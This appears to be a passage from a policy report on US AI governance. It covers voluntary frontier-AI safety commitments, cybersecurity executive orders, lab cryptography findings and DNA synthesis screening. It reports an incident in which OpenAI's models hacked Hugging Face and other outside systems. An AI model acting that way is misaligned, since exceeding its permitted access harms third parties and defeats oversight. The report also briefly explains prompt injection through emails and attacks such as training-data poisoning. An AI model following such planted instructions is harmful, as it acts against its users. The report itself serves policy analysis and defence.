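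Wang and her colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit the companies that make them and allow the public to verify them. Trump's accord improves on the first two counts, because hiring an auditor is a specific commitment and most of the signatories build frontier models. It is a step back on the third, because an auditor could find serious faults and the public might never hear of them.

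### How a promise can acquire force

The FTC can act against a company that deceives consumers about something important to them, even if no law required the company to make the claim. It has brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely said they belonged to voluntary transatlantic data privacy programmes. If a signatory advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place, the FTC would have a simple case. It could do little if a company missed the date for a board meeting, because the companies said only that they "will aim" to hold one, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

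The FTC may also be reluctant to sue. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that negotiates with the signatories. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

**Contracts.** The accord is probably not a contract, since the government gave the companies nothing in return. But customers could put its terms into their own contracts with the companies. A bank or federal agency that buys access to a model could insist on seeing the audit report, much as businesses already ask cloud providers for security audits. No contract of this kind has become public.

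Securities law punishes companies for false statements that matter to investors, so a signatory that sells shares must be careful about what it claims about its audits. Basu reported that Anthropic, in a prospectus that leaked in September, warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning mostly protects the company, because investors cannot later complain that they were not told about the risk.

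The board committee may matter more. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors can be personally liable if they knowingly ignore warnings about a central risk. Directors who receive an auditor's report would find it hard to claim they didn't know. But shareholders rarely win these cases, and any damages normally go to the company rather than to the people its product harmed.

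OpenAI already faces a class action in California over the July incident in which its models hacked Hugging Face. According to Duball, the plaintiffs rely on the state's computer-fraud statute, so their claim does not depend on the accord. In a future negligence case over an accident, however, a court would ask whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Plaintiffs could cite the four layers as precautions the industry had endorsed, and a developer that had all four in place could cite them in its defense.

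Lawmakers can make a promise compulsory once companies have shown that they can keep it. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI developers promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and California's 2025 frontier AI law required the largest of them to do so. Legislation is the most dependable way to make such commitments stick, but at the federal level it depends on Congress.

### Self-regulation or duties in law

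Supporters of self-regulation argue that companies understand their models better than officials do and can change their rules faster than Congress can. Trump told reporters that the models are "very complex" and hard for outsiders to get into. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a self-regulation standard but notes that it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered.

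The companies agreed to the accord's terms within weeks of the summer's incidents, much faster than a statute could have been passed. Their expertise is a good reason to let their engineers help write the tests, but a weaker reason to let a company judge its own results. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI had the expertise but failed to act on it.

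An outside auditor is supposed to solve this problem, but each company will choose and pay its own. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that careful auditors need rules to keep careless ones from undercutting them. Both writers work in a business that would gain from stricter rules, and Desai's company sells such audits, but they are right that auditors have an incentive to be careless. Congress faced the same problem in financial auditing after the energy company Enron collapsed, and in 2002 it created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

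Others want the law to go further than audits. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) calls the summer's incidents "a warning shot to us all". *Check Before Launch*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, calls voluntary review "not a durable solution" and proposes compulsory vetting by CAISI or by independent verification organisations. A model that failed could not be released to the public. Third Way concedes that CAISI would need far more money and staff.

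Some signatories do not regard the accord as enough. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start. In June OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. Trump, however, opposes new federal legislation on AI safety.

Members of Congress have offered two proposals besides the Hawley–Blumenthal bill on mandatory reviews. None of the three had become law by early December.

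- **The Great American AI Act** is a bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It appeared in the same week as OpenAI's blueprint.

- **The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act**, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that it would make some of today's AI a crime.

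The bill from Sanders and Casar would stop the work that the accord's signatories want to make safer, so it is hard to combine with self-regulation. Compulsory audits are easier to combine with self-regulation. Congress could leave the technical standards to the companies at first and require each company to publish its auditor's name, what the auditor examined and the main findings. The companies could also publish this information without a law. Wang and her colleagues suggest a public progress report six months after a commitment, which would be due at the end of March 2027 for the accord.

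## What cybersecurity duties do the orders create?

The president can require cybersecurity measures instead of relying on promises, because many of the networks he wants to protect belong to the government. Civilian agencies must patch software by CISA's deadlines, and in June 2026 Trump set dates for them to replace their encryption. Hospitals, banks and utilities are offered help. AI developers have no general federal duty to secure their models, although a discovery that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 shows how much can depend on the models' security.

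### Three aims in three orders

The orders aim to defend government systems against attackers who use AI, secure AI systems against theft and manipulation, and use AI to find and fix flaws in software. Biden signed Executive Order 14144 four days before he left office. Trump kept it but cut it back through Executive Order 14306 in June 2025, and addressed cybersecurity again a year later in section 2 of Executive Order 14409.

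| Aim | Order 14144 (January 2025) | Order 14306 (June 2025) | Order 14409, section 2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend government systems | Safer software, stronger encryption, and searches by CISA for intruders on agencies' networks | Keeps much of this, but drops a plan to make software suppliers prove that they follow secure practices | Tells CISA, the Pentagon and the committee for national security systems to give cyber defence priority |
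| Secure AI systems | Research on secure AI design; agencies must track flaws in AI software as they track other flaws | Drops the research, keeps the tracking | Nothing specific |
| Use AI to find and fix flaws | A pilot in the energy sector, a Defense Department programme, and data for researchers | Keeps only the opening of existing data | A clearinghouse for flaws, AI tools for defenders, and access to covered frontier models |

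Biden's section on AI contained nothing about censorship, but in 2025 the White House said it was shifting AI security work from censorship to managing vulnerabilities. Most of what Trump removed concerned the use of AI for defence, which he then made the centre of his own order. The arrival of Mythos in April 2026 probably explains the change.

In section 4 of the 2026 order, Trump also told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order relies on existing laws against identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud, and does not create a new crime, which only Congress could do.

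### Three days to patch

A 2014 statute lets the secretary of homeland security give civilian agencies compulsory security instructions, a power that CISA uses. On 10 June 2026, eight days after Trump signed his order, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04. Acting director Nick Andersen had presented the directive as a way to carry out the order, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026). CISA had probably started writing it before the order was signed, since eight days is very little time for such a document.

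Agencies must now rank flaws by risk. CyberScoop lists four warning signs:

- the affected system is open to the internet;
- an attacker could automate the whole attack;
- the attacker would gain control of the system;
- someone is already exploiting the flaw.

CISA's 2026 directive gives agencies three days to fix the most dangerous security flaws. The two older directives it combines usually gave them about two weeks for the worst flaws. Agencies may defer work on low-risk flaws (CISA, 2026). ExecutiveGov reports that agencies had 180 days to start meeting the new time limits, which puts that deadline at 7 December 2026.

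Three days is little time for a department to patch thousands of servers, but hackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into an attack within minutes. The security company Mandiant found that patches arrived an average of seven days after attacks, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and CISA cannot make agencies install patches that do not yet exist.

The directive does not bind contractors. However, CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that run or support their systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. A supplier may therefore have to meet the same time limits under its contract.

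### National security systems and the encryption deadlines

CISA has no authority over national security systems, the networks that handle intelligence, military command and classified information. An interagency committee sets policy for them, and the NSA oversees their security. In the 2026 order, Trump gave the committee and the Pentagon 30 days to take "appropriate and expeditious action" on cyber defence. He didn't specify anything they had to produce, so outsiders can hardly tell whether they complied.

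The rules on encryption are much more definite. Most secure connections today rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built such a machine, but spies can store encrypted messages now and read them if one is built. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems, which should resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

Trump's Executive Order 14412 of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), set the timetable for civilian agencies to move to quantum-resistant encryption. The federal deadline had been 2035 (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). The new dates in the table come from Traders Union's *U.S. sets post-quantum migration deadlines for federal systems through 2031* for civilian agencies and from an October announcement by the NSA (2026) for national security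 systems.

| Who must act | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of national security systems | Make sure that new commercial systems can support post-quantum algorithms | From 1 January 2027 |
| NIST | Finish a pilot migration on federal systems | 31 December 2027 |
| Owners of national security systems | Phase out old systems that cannot support the algorithms | 2030 |
| Civilian agencies, for their most valuable systems | Use post-quantum methods to agree on secret keys | End of 2030 |
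| Civilian agencies, for the same systems | Use post-quantum digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program | End of 2031 |

### Help for hospitals, banks and utilities

These orders add no security rules for hospitals and banks, which already have them under older laws. Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury announced separate help for financial firms moving to post-quantum encryption (Geller, 2026, *Treasury to help financial firms transition to quantum-resistant encryption*).

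In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that operators of critical infrastructure had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. Some of the signatories sell defences against such attacks. But the Congressional Research Service could not tell how CISA would pay for more services. A model that finds flaws is also of limited use to a small hospital, which seldom writes its own software and needs someone to install the patches.

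### One flaw's path through Gold Eagle

Trump also gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House (2026) launched it as "Gold Eagle" on 14 July, 12 days late. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

Suppose a bank's security team points a frontier model at a free software library that opens compressed files, and the model finds a flaw. Anyone who sends a specially made file can take over the server that opens it. If the bank uses the clearinghouse, events would probably go like this:

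1. **Report.** The bank submits the flaw through VINCE, a reporting system at Carnegie Mellon University. It could also write straight to the volunteers who maintain the library, as most finders do.
2. **Sorting.** Software merges duplicate reports, which are common when many people run similar models on the same code, and ranks what remains.
3. **Human review.** Analysts at the university's CERT Coordination Center check the flaw and decide whether to coordinate a response.
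4. **Repair.** The maintainers write a patch, perhaps with help from experts in the clearinghouse. The centre quietly warns companies that use the library in their own products.
5. **Release.** The maintainers publish the patch. Attackers can now compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong.
6. **Installation.** A civilian agency may have three days under CISA's directive. A hospital can take as long as it likes.

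Gold Eagle's staff cannot order anyone to report a flaw, write a patch or install one.

The White House said at the launch that the clearinghouse was already receiving reports. No figures on the flaws it has helped to fix appear to have become public since. It also seems to have no new money, since the White House said it would use "existing authorities and resources". Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the Carnegie Mellon centre has too few analysts for a programme of this size. Reports could wait for weeks or months in step 3.

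Alex Stamos, security chief of the company Corridor, sees no need for the clearinghouse. He argues that Congress gave the job to CISA and that the government should rebuild that agency after Trump's cuts. Private alternatives also exist, including projects from IBM and the Linux Foundation. Dan Lorenc, whose company Chainguard runs another, doubts that many people will report to Gold Eagle first, but thinks the government has an important role in telling people which flaws matter and what to do about them. That seems right, because the government, unlike a volunteer maintainer, knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting.

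The choice of the Treasury is harder to defend. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which gave the department a head start, but researchers have worked with CISA and the Carnegie Mellon centre for years. A store of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target for hackers. *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau had to disconnect some of its systems in November after a cyber incident. The incident is only weak evidence about Gold Eagle, because Gold Eagle's reports go to Carnegie Mellon.

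### Securing the models themselves

Trump kept only one AI security duty from Biden's order, tracking flaws in AI software, and it is harder than it sounds. A programmer fixes an ordinary flaw by correcting the code and sending out a patch. But if an attacker hides an instruction in an email and an AI agent that reads the email follows it, there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can retrain the model or filter its inputs, but the attacker can try new wording.

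NIST gives the most detailed federal advice on such problems, though private developers don't have to follow it. Its March 2025 guide describes how attackers can corrupt a model's training data, disguise an input so that the model misreads it, extract private data, or plant instructions as in the email example. In August 2025 NIST proposed "overlays" that adapt its standard catalogue of security controls to chatbots and AI agents. Agencies already have to use the catalogue, so finished overlays would carry more weight inside government than most NIST advice. NIST's draft profile of December 2025 covers securing AI, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use it, under the headings "Secure", "Defend" and "Thwart".

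On 5 June 2026, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which addresses theft of AI models. It tells the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this work could include sharing information, joint testing and research, and technical support. The memorandum assigns these tasks to officials, so a developer with poor data centre security does not violate it.

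### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered mathematical flaws in cryptographic algorithms on which internet security depends. They did not say which algorithms or publish their methods, but they saw no immediate danger to the public.

Much of the public confusion came from separate papers that Anthropic had published days earlier on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the post-quantum standards that agencies are about to install. Otto reported that Anthropic had found no practical way to break either standard but was now "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. The unpublished findings concern cryptography already in use and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, as Johnson (2026) explains in *OpenAI, Anthropic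 say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*.

Outsiders cannot check the unpublished findings. Checking was easier in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) pointed out that anyone with the code could run that attack and see whether it recovered the keys.

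The NSA responded on 2 December, before the companies went public, by advising owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography (NSA, 2026). The announcement set no new deadline, but the purchasing rule was due to take effect 30 days later, on 1 January. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) notes that the NSA's list of steps starts with an inventory of the cryptography in use. That step alone could take a large department months. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

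Moving quickly to the new standards still makes sense, even though Anthropic has just made them slightly less trustworthy. The old algorithms have weaknesses serious enough to alarm the NSA, and the new ones have no known practical break. The NSA also wants systems that can switch algorithms later without new hardware, which is a sensible precaution against further surprises.

### Can the NSA order a pause?

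The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported a request from the administration, but said it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. The NSA disputed these reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

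If the NSA did ask, the companies were probably free to refuse. No statute gives the agency a general power to stop private mathematical research. Officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls, but that would not normally include a company's own discovery. A 1951 law lets the government keep a patent application secret, but researchers need not apply for a patent. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which contains a no-licensing clause, does not give the NSA power to stop the research either.

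The Commerce Department has more power, because encryption technology has long been under export control. It might be able to stop a company from sending an unpublished attack abroad or showing it to foreign staff. It would have much more trouble stopping Americans from doing the research, and a ban on publishing the results would face First Amendment objections.

The NSA faced the same limits in the 1970s, when academics began to publish serious work on cryptography. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and lifted it after protests. In 1981 an academic study group recommended that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication.

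Even a request can put pressure on developers, who remember the letter that took Fable 5 offline. VandeHei reports that the NSA sometimes delays unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". This appears to conflict with the White House's insistence in July that release decisions rest entirely with the companies.

### Restraint or more research

The case for a pause is that agencies need time to change their encryption. Civilian agencies have until the end of 2030 to replace their methods for agreeing on encryption keys, and some devices will need new hardware. According to VandeHei, the companies have not cracked the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials fear that China might steal the results if they succeed. The developers set their own security standards, so the government cannot be sure that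 the work is secure.

Anthropic and OpenAI answer that American labs are not the only ones doing research. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate work will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Cryptographers also learn to trust a system by trying to break it and failing. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who said in July that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis" because the world is just now choosing its new algorithms.

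A pause would buy useful time only if foreign researchers are well behind, and few people outside the intelligence agencies can judge that. It would also do harm if it stopped work on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, because a serious weakness in either would do much less damage if found in 2027 than in 2031, after agencies and banks have widely installed them.

The case for limiting who can see an unpublished attack is stronger. The companies say they have already restricted access to their findings and tightened security around their most capable models, which partly meets what the NSA reportedly wanted. Coordinating all further work with the NSA is more awkward, because a codebreaking agency would learn of every new weakness before the people who rely on the code. In this case, though, the NSA warned the public sooner than the companies had expected.

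## How do executive orders address biological risks from AI?

Someone who wants to start an epidemic needs a physical pathogen, so presidents have aimed most of their policy on AI and biology at the making of synthetic DNA and RNA, which turns a digital design into physical material. In November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require federally funded researchers to buy these materials only from suppliers that check orders and customers. Privately funded laboratories may still buy from anyone, and no order now in force requires AI developers to test their models for biological risks.

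### Why policy starts with DNA

DNA and RNA, known as nucleic acids, store genetic instructions as a sequence of chemical units called nucleotides. A customer sends a company the sequence as text, and the company makes the molecule and mails it. Some laboratories instead make DNA on site with their own machine, called a benchtop synthesizer.

Mehta and Hopkins (2026) write in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that AI now affects nearly every step of developing a biological weapon, from the first idea to dispersal. They still treat synthesis as the main chokepoint, because a design is harmless until somebody makes it. Legitimate research also depends on synthesis. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported using AI to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They had to test about 300 designs in the laboratory to find the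 16 that worked.

Worries about synthetic DNA are older than the AI boom. In 2002, researchers in New York built a working poliovirus using its published sequence and DNA that anyone could order. Four years later, a reporter for *The Guardian* had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how these episodes pushed companies, and then the government, toward screening DNA orders.

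DNA synthesis is an imperfect chokepoint because the industry has more than 700 known providers. Only a small fraction of them have screening that outsiders can identify, according to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, also says that people can modify organisms in many ways that don't require building DNA from scratch (quoted in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). But 700 companies are still much easier to supervise than every laboratory, or everyone with access to a chatbot.

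### What a supplier checks

Synthesis screening means checking what a customer orders and who the customer is.

Software first compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones, so a specialist often has to check whether a matching order is dangerous. The supplier also checks that the customer is real and has a plausible reason for the order, then keeps records so that investigators can trace the material later.

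Specialist review is the expensive part of screening. In 2009, two of the largest DNA makers proposed replacing human review with an automatic check against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep updating. This would have been faster and cheaper, but critics thought it would miss too much, and the companies withdrew the proposal within months. Cost is still a problem because DNA keeps getting cheaper while a biologist's time does not. Short sequences add to the cost because they produce more false alarms.

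### Biden's framework

Federal guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA dates from 2010 and was voluntary for more than a decade. In section 4.4 of Executive Order 14110, Biden told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework and told agencies that fund biology to make following it a condition of their grants. He also commissioned a National Academies study, which concluded in March 2025 that AI tools could design simple things such as toxins but not a new virus. Six months later, Arc and Stanford reported AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria, which made part of that conclusion out of date.

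OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, released on 29 April 2024, bound buyers of synthetic DNA. A university with federal life sciences funding could buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers were not required to follow it, but those that didn't lost these customers.

Suppliers attested to their own compliance with the White House nucleic acid screening framework. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is a single paragraph in which the company "self-attests" that it complies and promises to update the statement if anything changes. Suppliers could also choose their own screening software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

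### A replacement 15 months late

In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, on which the framework was based. On 5 May, nine days after the framework's first stage was due to start, he signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework and 180 days to produce a strategy for research that receives no federal funding.

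The AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for replacement screening rules that would require institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen both sequences and customers. The government would enforce this requirement instead of relying on suppliers' word. Under the plan, OSTP would help suppliers share data about suspicious customers, and CAISI would work with security agencies to evaluate AI models for national security risks, including biological ones.

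The 90-day deadline passed in August 2025, but the White House didn't issue the new policy, a memorandum known as NSTM-6, until 5 November 2026. Until then, grant recipients had a framework that the government had promised to replace. Trump appears to have signed no separate executive order on biosecurity in 2026, so the policy rests on his May 2025 order.

The table draws on *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* for the older text and on the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* for the newer one.

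| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Recipients of federal life sciences money | The same, including organisations that receive the money second-hand |
| Shortest sequence to screen | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Proof that screening works | The supplier's own statement | NIST tests and verifies the screening service |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on their sale | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
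| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screening services also report directly to authorities such as the FBI |

The change from self-attestation to testing is the biggest improvement, since the old framework provided no way to distinguish a careful supplier from one that had only posted a statement. Penalties are also much clearer. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole university. A university that falsely certifies compliance could also face a case under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government.

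None of this is fully in force. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions dated 30 November 2026, still describes the buying requirement as something to prepare for. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Before then, NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening services, and the health department has to publish a list of approved suppliers. NIST's duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford, quoted by 王, doubts there will be enough money for so much work in so little time.

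The Action Plan's data-sharing idea has made less visible progress. Reporting a suspicious order to the FBI is useful, but it does not warn the next supplier the same customer tries.

### How well does screening work?

In a test approved by the FBI and described in 2024, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus's genome from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The test took place before any federal funding condition applied, so it shows how poorly voluntary screening worked but is weak evidence of how suppliers will behave once NIST is testing them.

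In a 2025 Microsoft-led paper in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues tested the screening software instead of the suppliers. They used openly available AI tools to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran these through four screening tools. The tools missed many variants. After the developers patched the software, it caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed variants would have been dangerous.

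This result is less worrying than it may seem because screening software can be patched, provided that somebody keeps testing it and suppliers install the updates. A fixed list of sequences would become outdated, and NIST's testing will be most useful if it includes AI-designed sequences, as NTI wants.

Designers of AI tools could also help suppliers recognise where a design came from. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* reports that Google DeepMind has built a prototype, SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins without spoiling their function. But a malicious user can pick a tool that adds no mark.

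Supporters of screening think more work is needed. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the funder Sentinel Bio, sets two targets for 2030: more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

### How much do models help a novice?

Models do very well on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists with internet access got 22% right on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 got 44%.

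Other studies compare how well people do a task with and without a model. Anthropic had volunteers draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders gave an average score of 63% to those who had Claude Opus 4 and 25% to those who had only the internet. The company released the model in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had. In 2026, researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without them on computer-based biology tasks.

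Laboratory results were quite different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), by the research group Active Site, describes a randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. Half could use leading AI models and half only the internet, and both groups attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The best estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, but the data were also compatible with no improvement or with one of more than twofold.

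The bench trial is the best evidence on novices because it measured what people could physically do. But its participants used models from mid-2025, and models have improved greatly since then. No comparable trial of late-2026 models appears to be public. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills the novices lacked and might gain more from good advice.

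This uncertainty matters less for screening than for rules on models, because a supplier that spots a dangerous order stops it whether or not an AI helped the customer. Meanwhile, federal policy on the models themselves has weakened. The duty to report on biology models lapsed with Biden's order, and the remaining measures, CAISI's testing agreements and the September accord, are voluntary.

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats DNA screening as one of four areas of prevention, alongside general-purpose models, specialised biology tools and the data used to train them. The federal government has a detailed policy only for DNA screening.

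### A private firm buys abroad

Suppose an investor-funded start-up in Ohio has never had a federal grant. It orders a 900-nucleotide gene of a dangerous bacterium from a supplier in a country with no screening law. Several rules might apply.

| Instrument | Does it require anyone to screen this order? |
|---|---|
| 2026 screening policy | No, because the firm takes no federal money |
| Federal guidance of 2023 | No, it is voluntary |
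| Industry code of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium | Only if the supplier has joined |
| Rules on "select agents", the most dangerous pathogens and toxins | No, though the firm needs government permission to hold certain sequences, such as the genomes of some viruses |
| Senate bill S. 3741 | Probably, if it becomes law and its rules cover foreign sellers |

Whether a DNA order is screened depends mostly on the supplier. China has no national screening policy, but BGI, one of its largest DNA makers, belongs to the consortium and says it screens. A supplier that also sells to American universities will need to be on the approved list and may find it simplest to screen all its customers. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

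An estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A policy tied to federal funding reaches the other three-quarters, but these figures describe honest researchers, and someone planning an attack can choose to buy without a grant. The public list of approved suppliers may even help such a buyer by showing which suppliers are not on it. Monrad and colleagues want policy to leave bad actors unsure which suppliers would let an order through, which is hard to reconcile with a list that every grant recipient must be able to read.

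The funding condition also leaves smaller gaps. Esvelt worries about sequences below the 50-nucleotide limit. Biden's framework would have required suppliers, from October 2026, to look for short orders that could be joined into a longer sequence. Gronvall notes that the rules on benchtop machines cover only new ones. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines.

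### Cost and research freedom

Screening costs burden small DNA makers most, because a large company can spread the cost of a screening team over many orders. Mehta and Hopkins warn that strict rules could entrench the companies that already dominate the market. They propose a competitive market in outside screening services, nearly all of which are American, so that small suppliers can hire one if they cannot afford their own screening team.

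Large suppliers mostly want the rules. Twist and Ginkgo, two American biotechnology companies, have endorsed screening bills that would impose on their competitors a cost the two companies already bear. Their commercial interest does not make the argument for the bills wrong. The White House policy acknowledges that responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip the checks.

Executive Order 14292 has met much more resistance over its other half, which restricts "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or do more harm. In July 2026 the administration published a policy ending federal support for such work, with implementation due in mid-November. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) lists the main changes:

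- The policy covers all pathogens, where earlier rules concentrated on those that might cause a pandemic.
- It bars funding for seven kinds of research, including work that helps a pathogen evade the immune system and attempts to revive extinct ones.
- It also bars money for "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules.
- Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis.

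CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argued the policy would hurt the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. It would prefer investment in safe facilities and training. Gronvall expects a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the wording is so vague that officials could apply it too loosely or too harshly.

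The administration replies that some experiments carry risks that no likely benefit can justify, and that the policy does not ban the development of essential medical products. The first point is hard to dispute for a revived pandemic virus, but much less convincing for tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Screening burdens science far less, because a researcher with a good reason for an order can still get it filled.

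### Bills that would cover every supplier

An executive order can attach conditions to grants, but only a statute can impose a duty on every DNA seller. *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggested that Congress clarify the government's powers under the laws on dangerous pathogens. The July 2026 policy still left the issue of privately funded gain-of-function research for an interagency group to explore.

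In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). It would have the commerce secretary write binding rules on synthesis. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. In June, scientists, security experts and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for mandatory screening and record-keeping.

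Either bill could deal with the Ohio start-up by making screening a condition of selling to Americans. The United States buys 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so few large foreign suppliers would want to lose those customers. The rule would be harder to enforce against small suppliers, because a tube of DNA fits in an envelope and a customs officer cannot tell what it encodes. The European Union is considering a similar requirement, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue, which would leave suppliers that don't screen with fewer places to sell.

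Neither American bill had become law by early December 2026. If they don't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they will expire and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. NTI wants the sponsors to agree on a single text and get it passed early in the new Congress, several months before the funding policy takes full effect.

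## How do federal purchasing rules set standards for AI companies?

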